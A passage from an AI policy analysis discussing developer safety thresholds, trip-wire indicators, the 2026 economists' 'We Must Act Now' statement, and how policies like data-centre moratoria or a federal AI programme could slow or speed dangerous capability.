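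Developers also judge whether they have reached their own thresholds, and they would lose a great deal by halting. Anthropic and Cotra, for example, disagree about whether Anthropic has already met its threshold for faster progress. A rule that names an outside evaluator would help with such disputes. Developers sometimes act on their own tests despite real losses, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

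*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues against treating any indicator as a trip wire that sets off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to stay hard for years, and thresholds like those would have been poor reasons for emergency measures. The paper recommends using indicators to give officials a shared vocabulary for continuing assessment. Its objection to trip wires is strong for drastic responses, since a false alarm that halted an industry would be very expensive and would discredit the next alarm. The objection is much weaker for minor responses. For instance, a test result could automatically trigger an outside review within two weeks, and people who had read the review would then decide whether to call a halt. Without at least that much commitment, officials could keep assessing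 until it was too late to act.

### Do warnings lead to action?

In July 2026, many economists called for action before the statistics had given them clear grounds for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The four-sentence text warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, directs the lab, whose twelve measures had shown no decisive evidence less than two weeks earlier. Another organiser, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

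Individual experts had changed their minds too. Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 forecast of AI's effect on productivity was among the lowest, signed the statement. He also told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. So experts can become worried even while economic statistics show little disruption.

The statement was easy to sign, though, because it commits nobody to anything specific. Its last sentence, quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), calls for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. Henderson's *This is something* compares the statement to a joke about politicians who reason that something must be done, and that this is something. The criticism has some merit, since the statement proposes no law, threshold or deadline. The only risk it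 mentions is large-scale job loss, and a government could do everything it recommends and still be unable to detect or stop a dangerous agent.

Lawmakers have been slower than the economists. In a spring 2026 letter, labour groups complained that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation nearly two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI policy, HR Dive reported. Of the six policies described in the forecasting survey, economists liked job retraining best, with 72% in favour, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.

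Economic alarm can still slow AI development by accident. Guggenheim reported in July that support for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among Democrats. A moratorium would limit the chips available for building more capable agents, whatever its supporters' reasons.

It could just as easily do the opposite. Another of the six policies was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year in federal money to speed up AI research and expand infrastructure. Economists expected it to raise growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030, tied with retraining for the largest gain of the six. A government worried mainly about growth might well choose it, and so bring dangerous capability closer.
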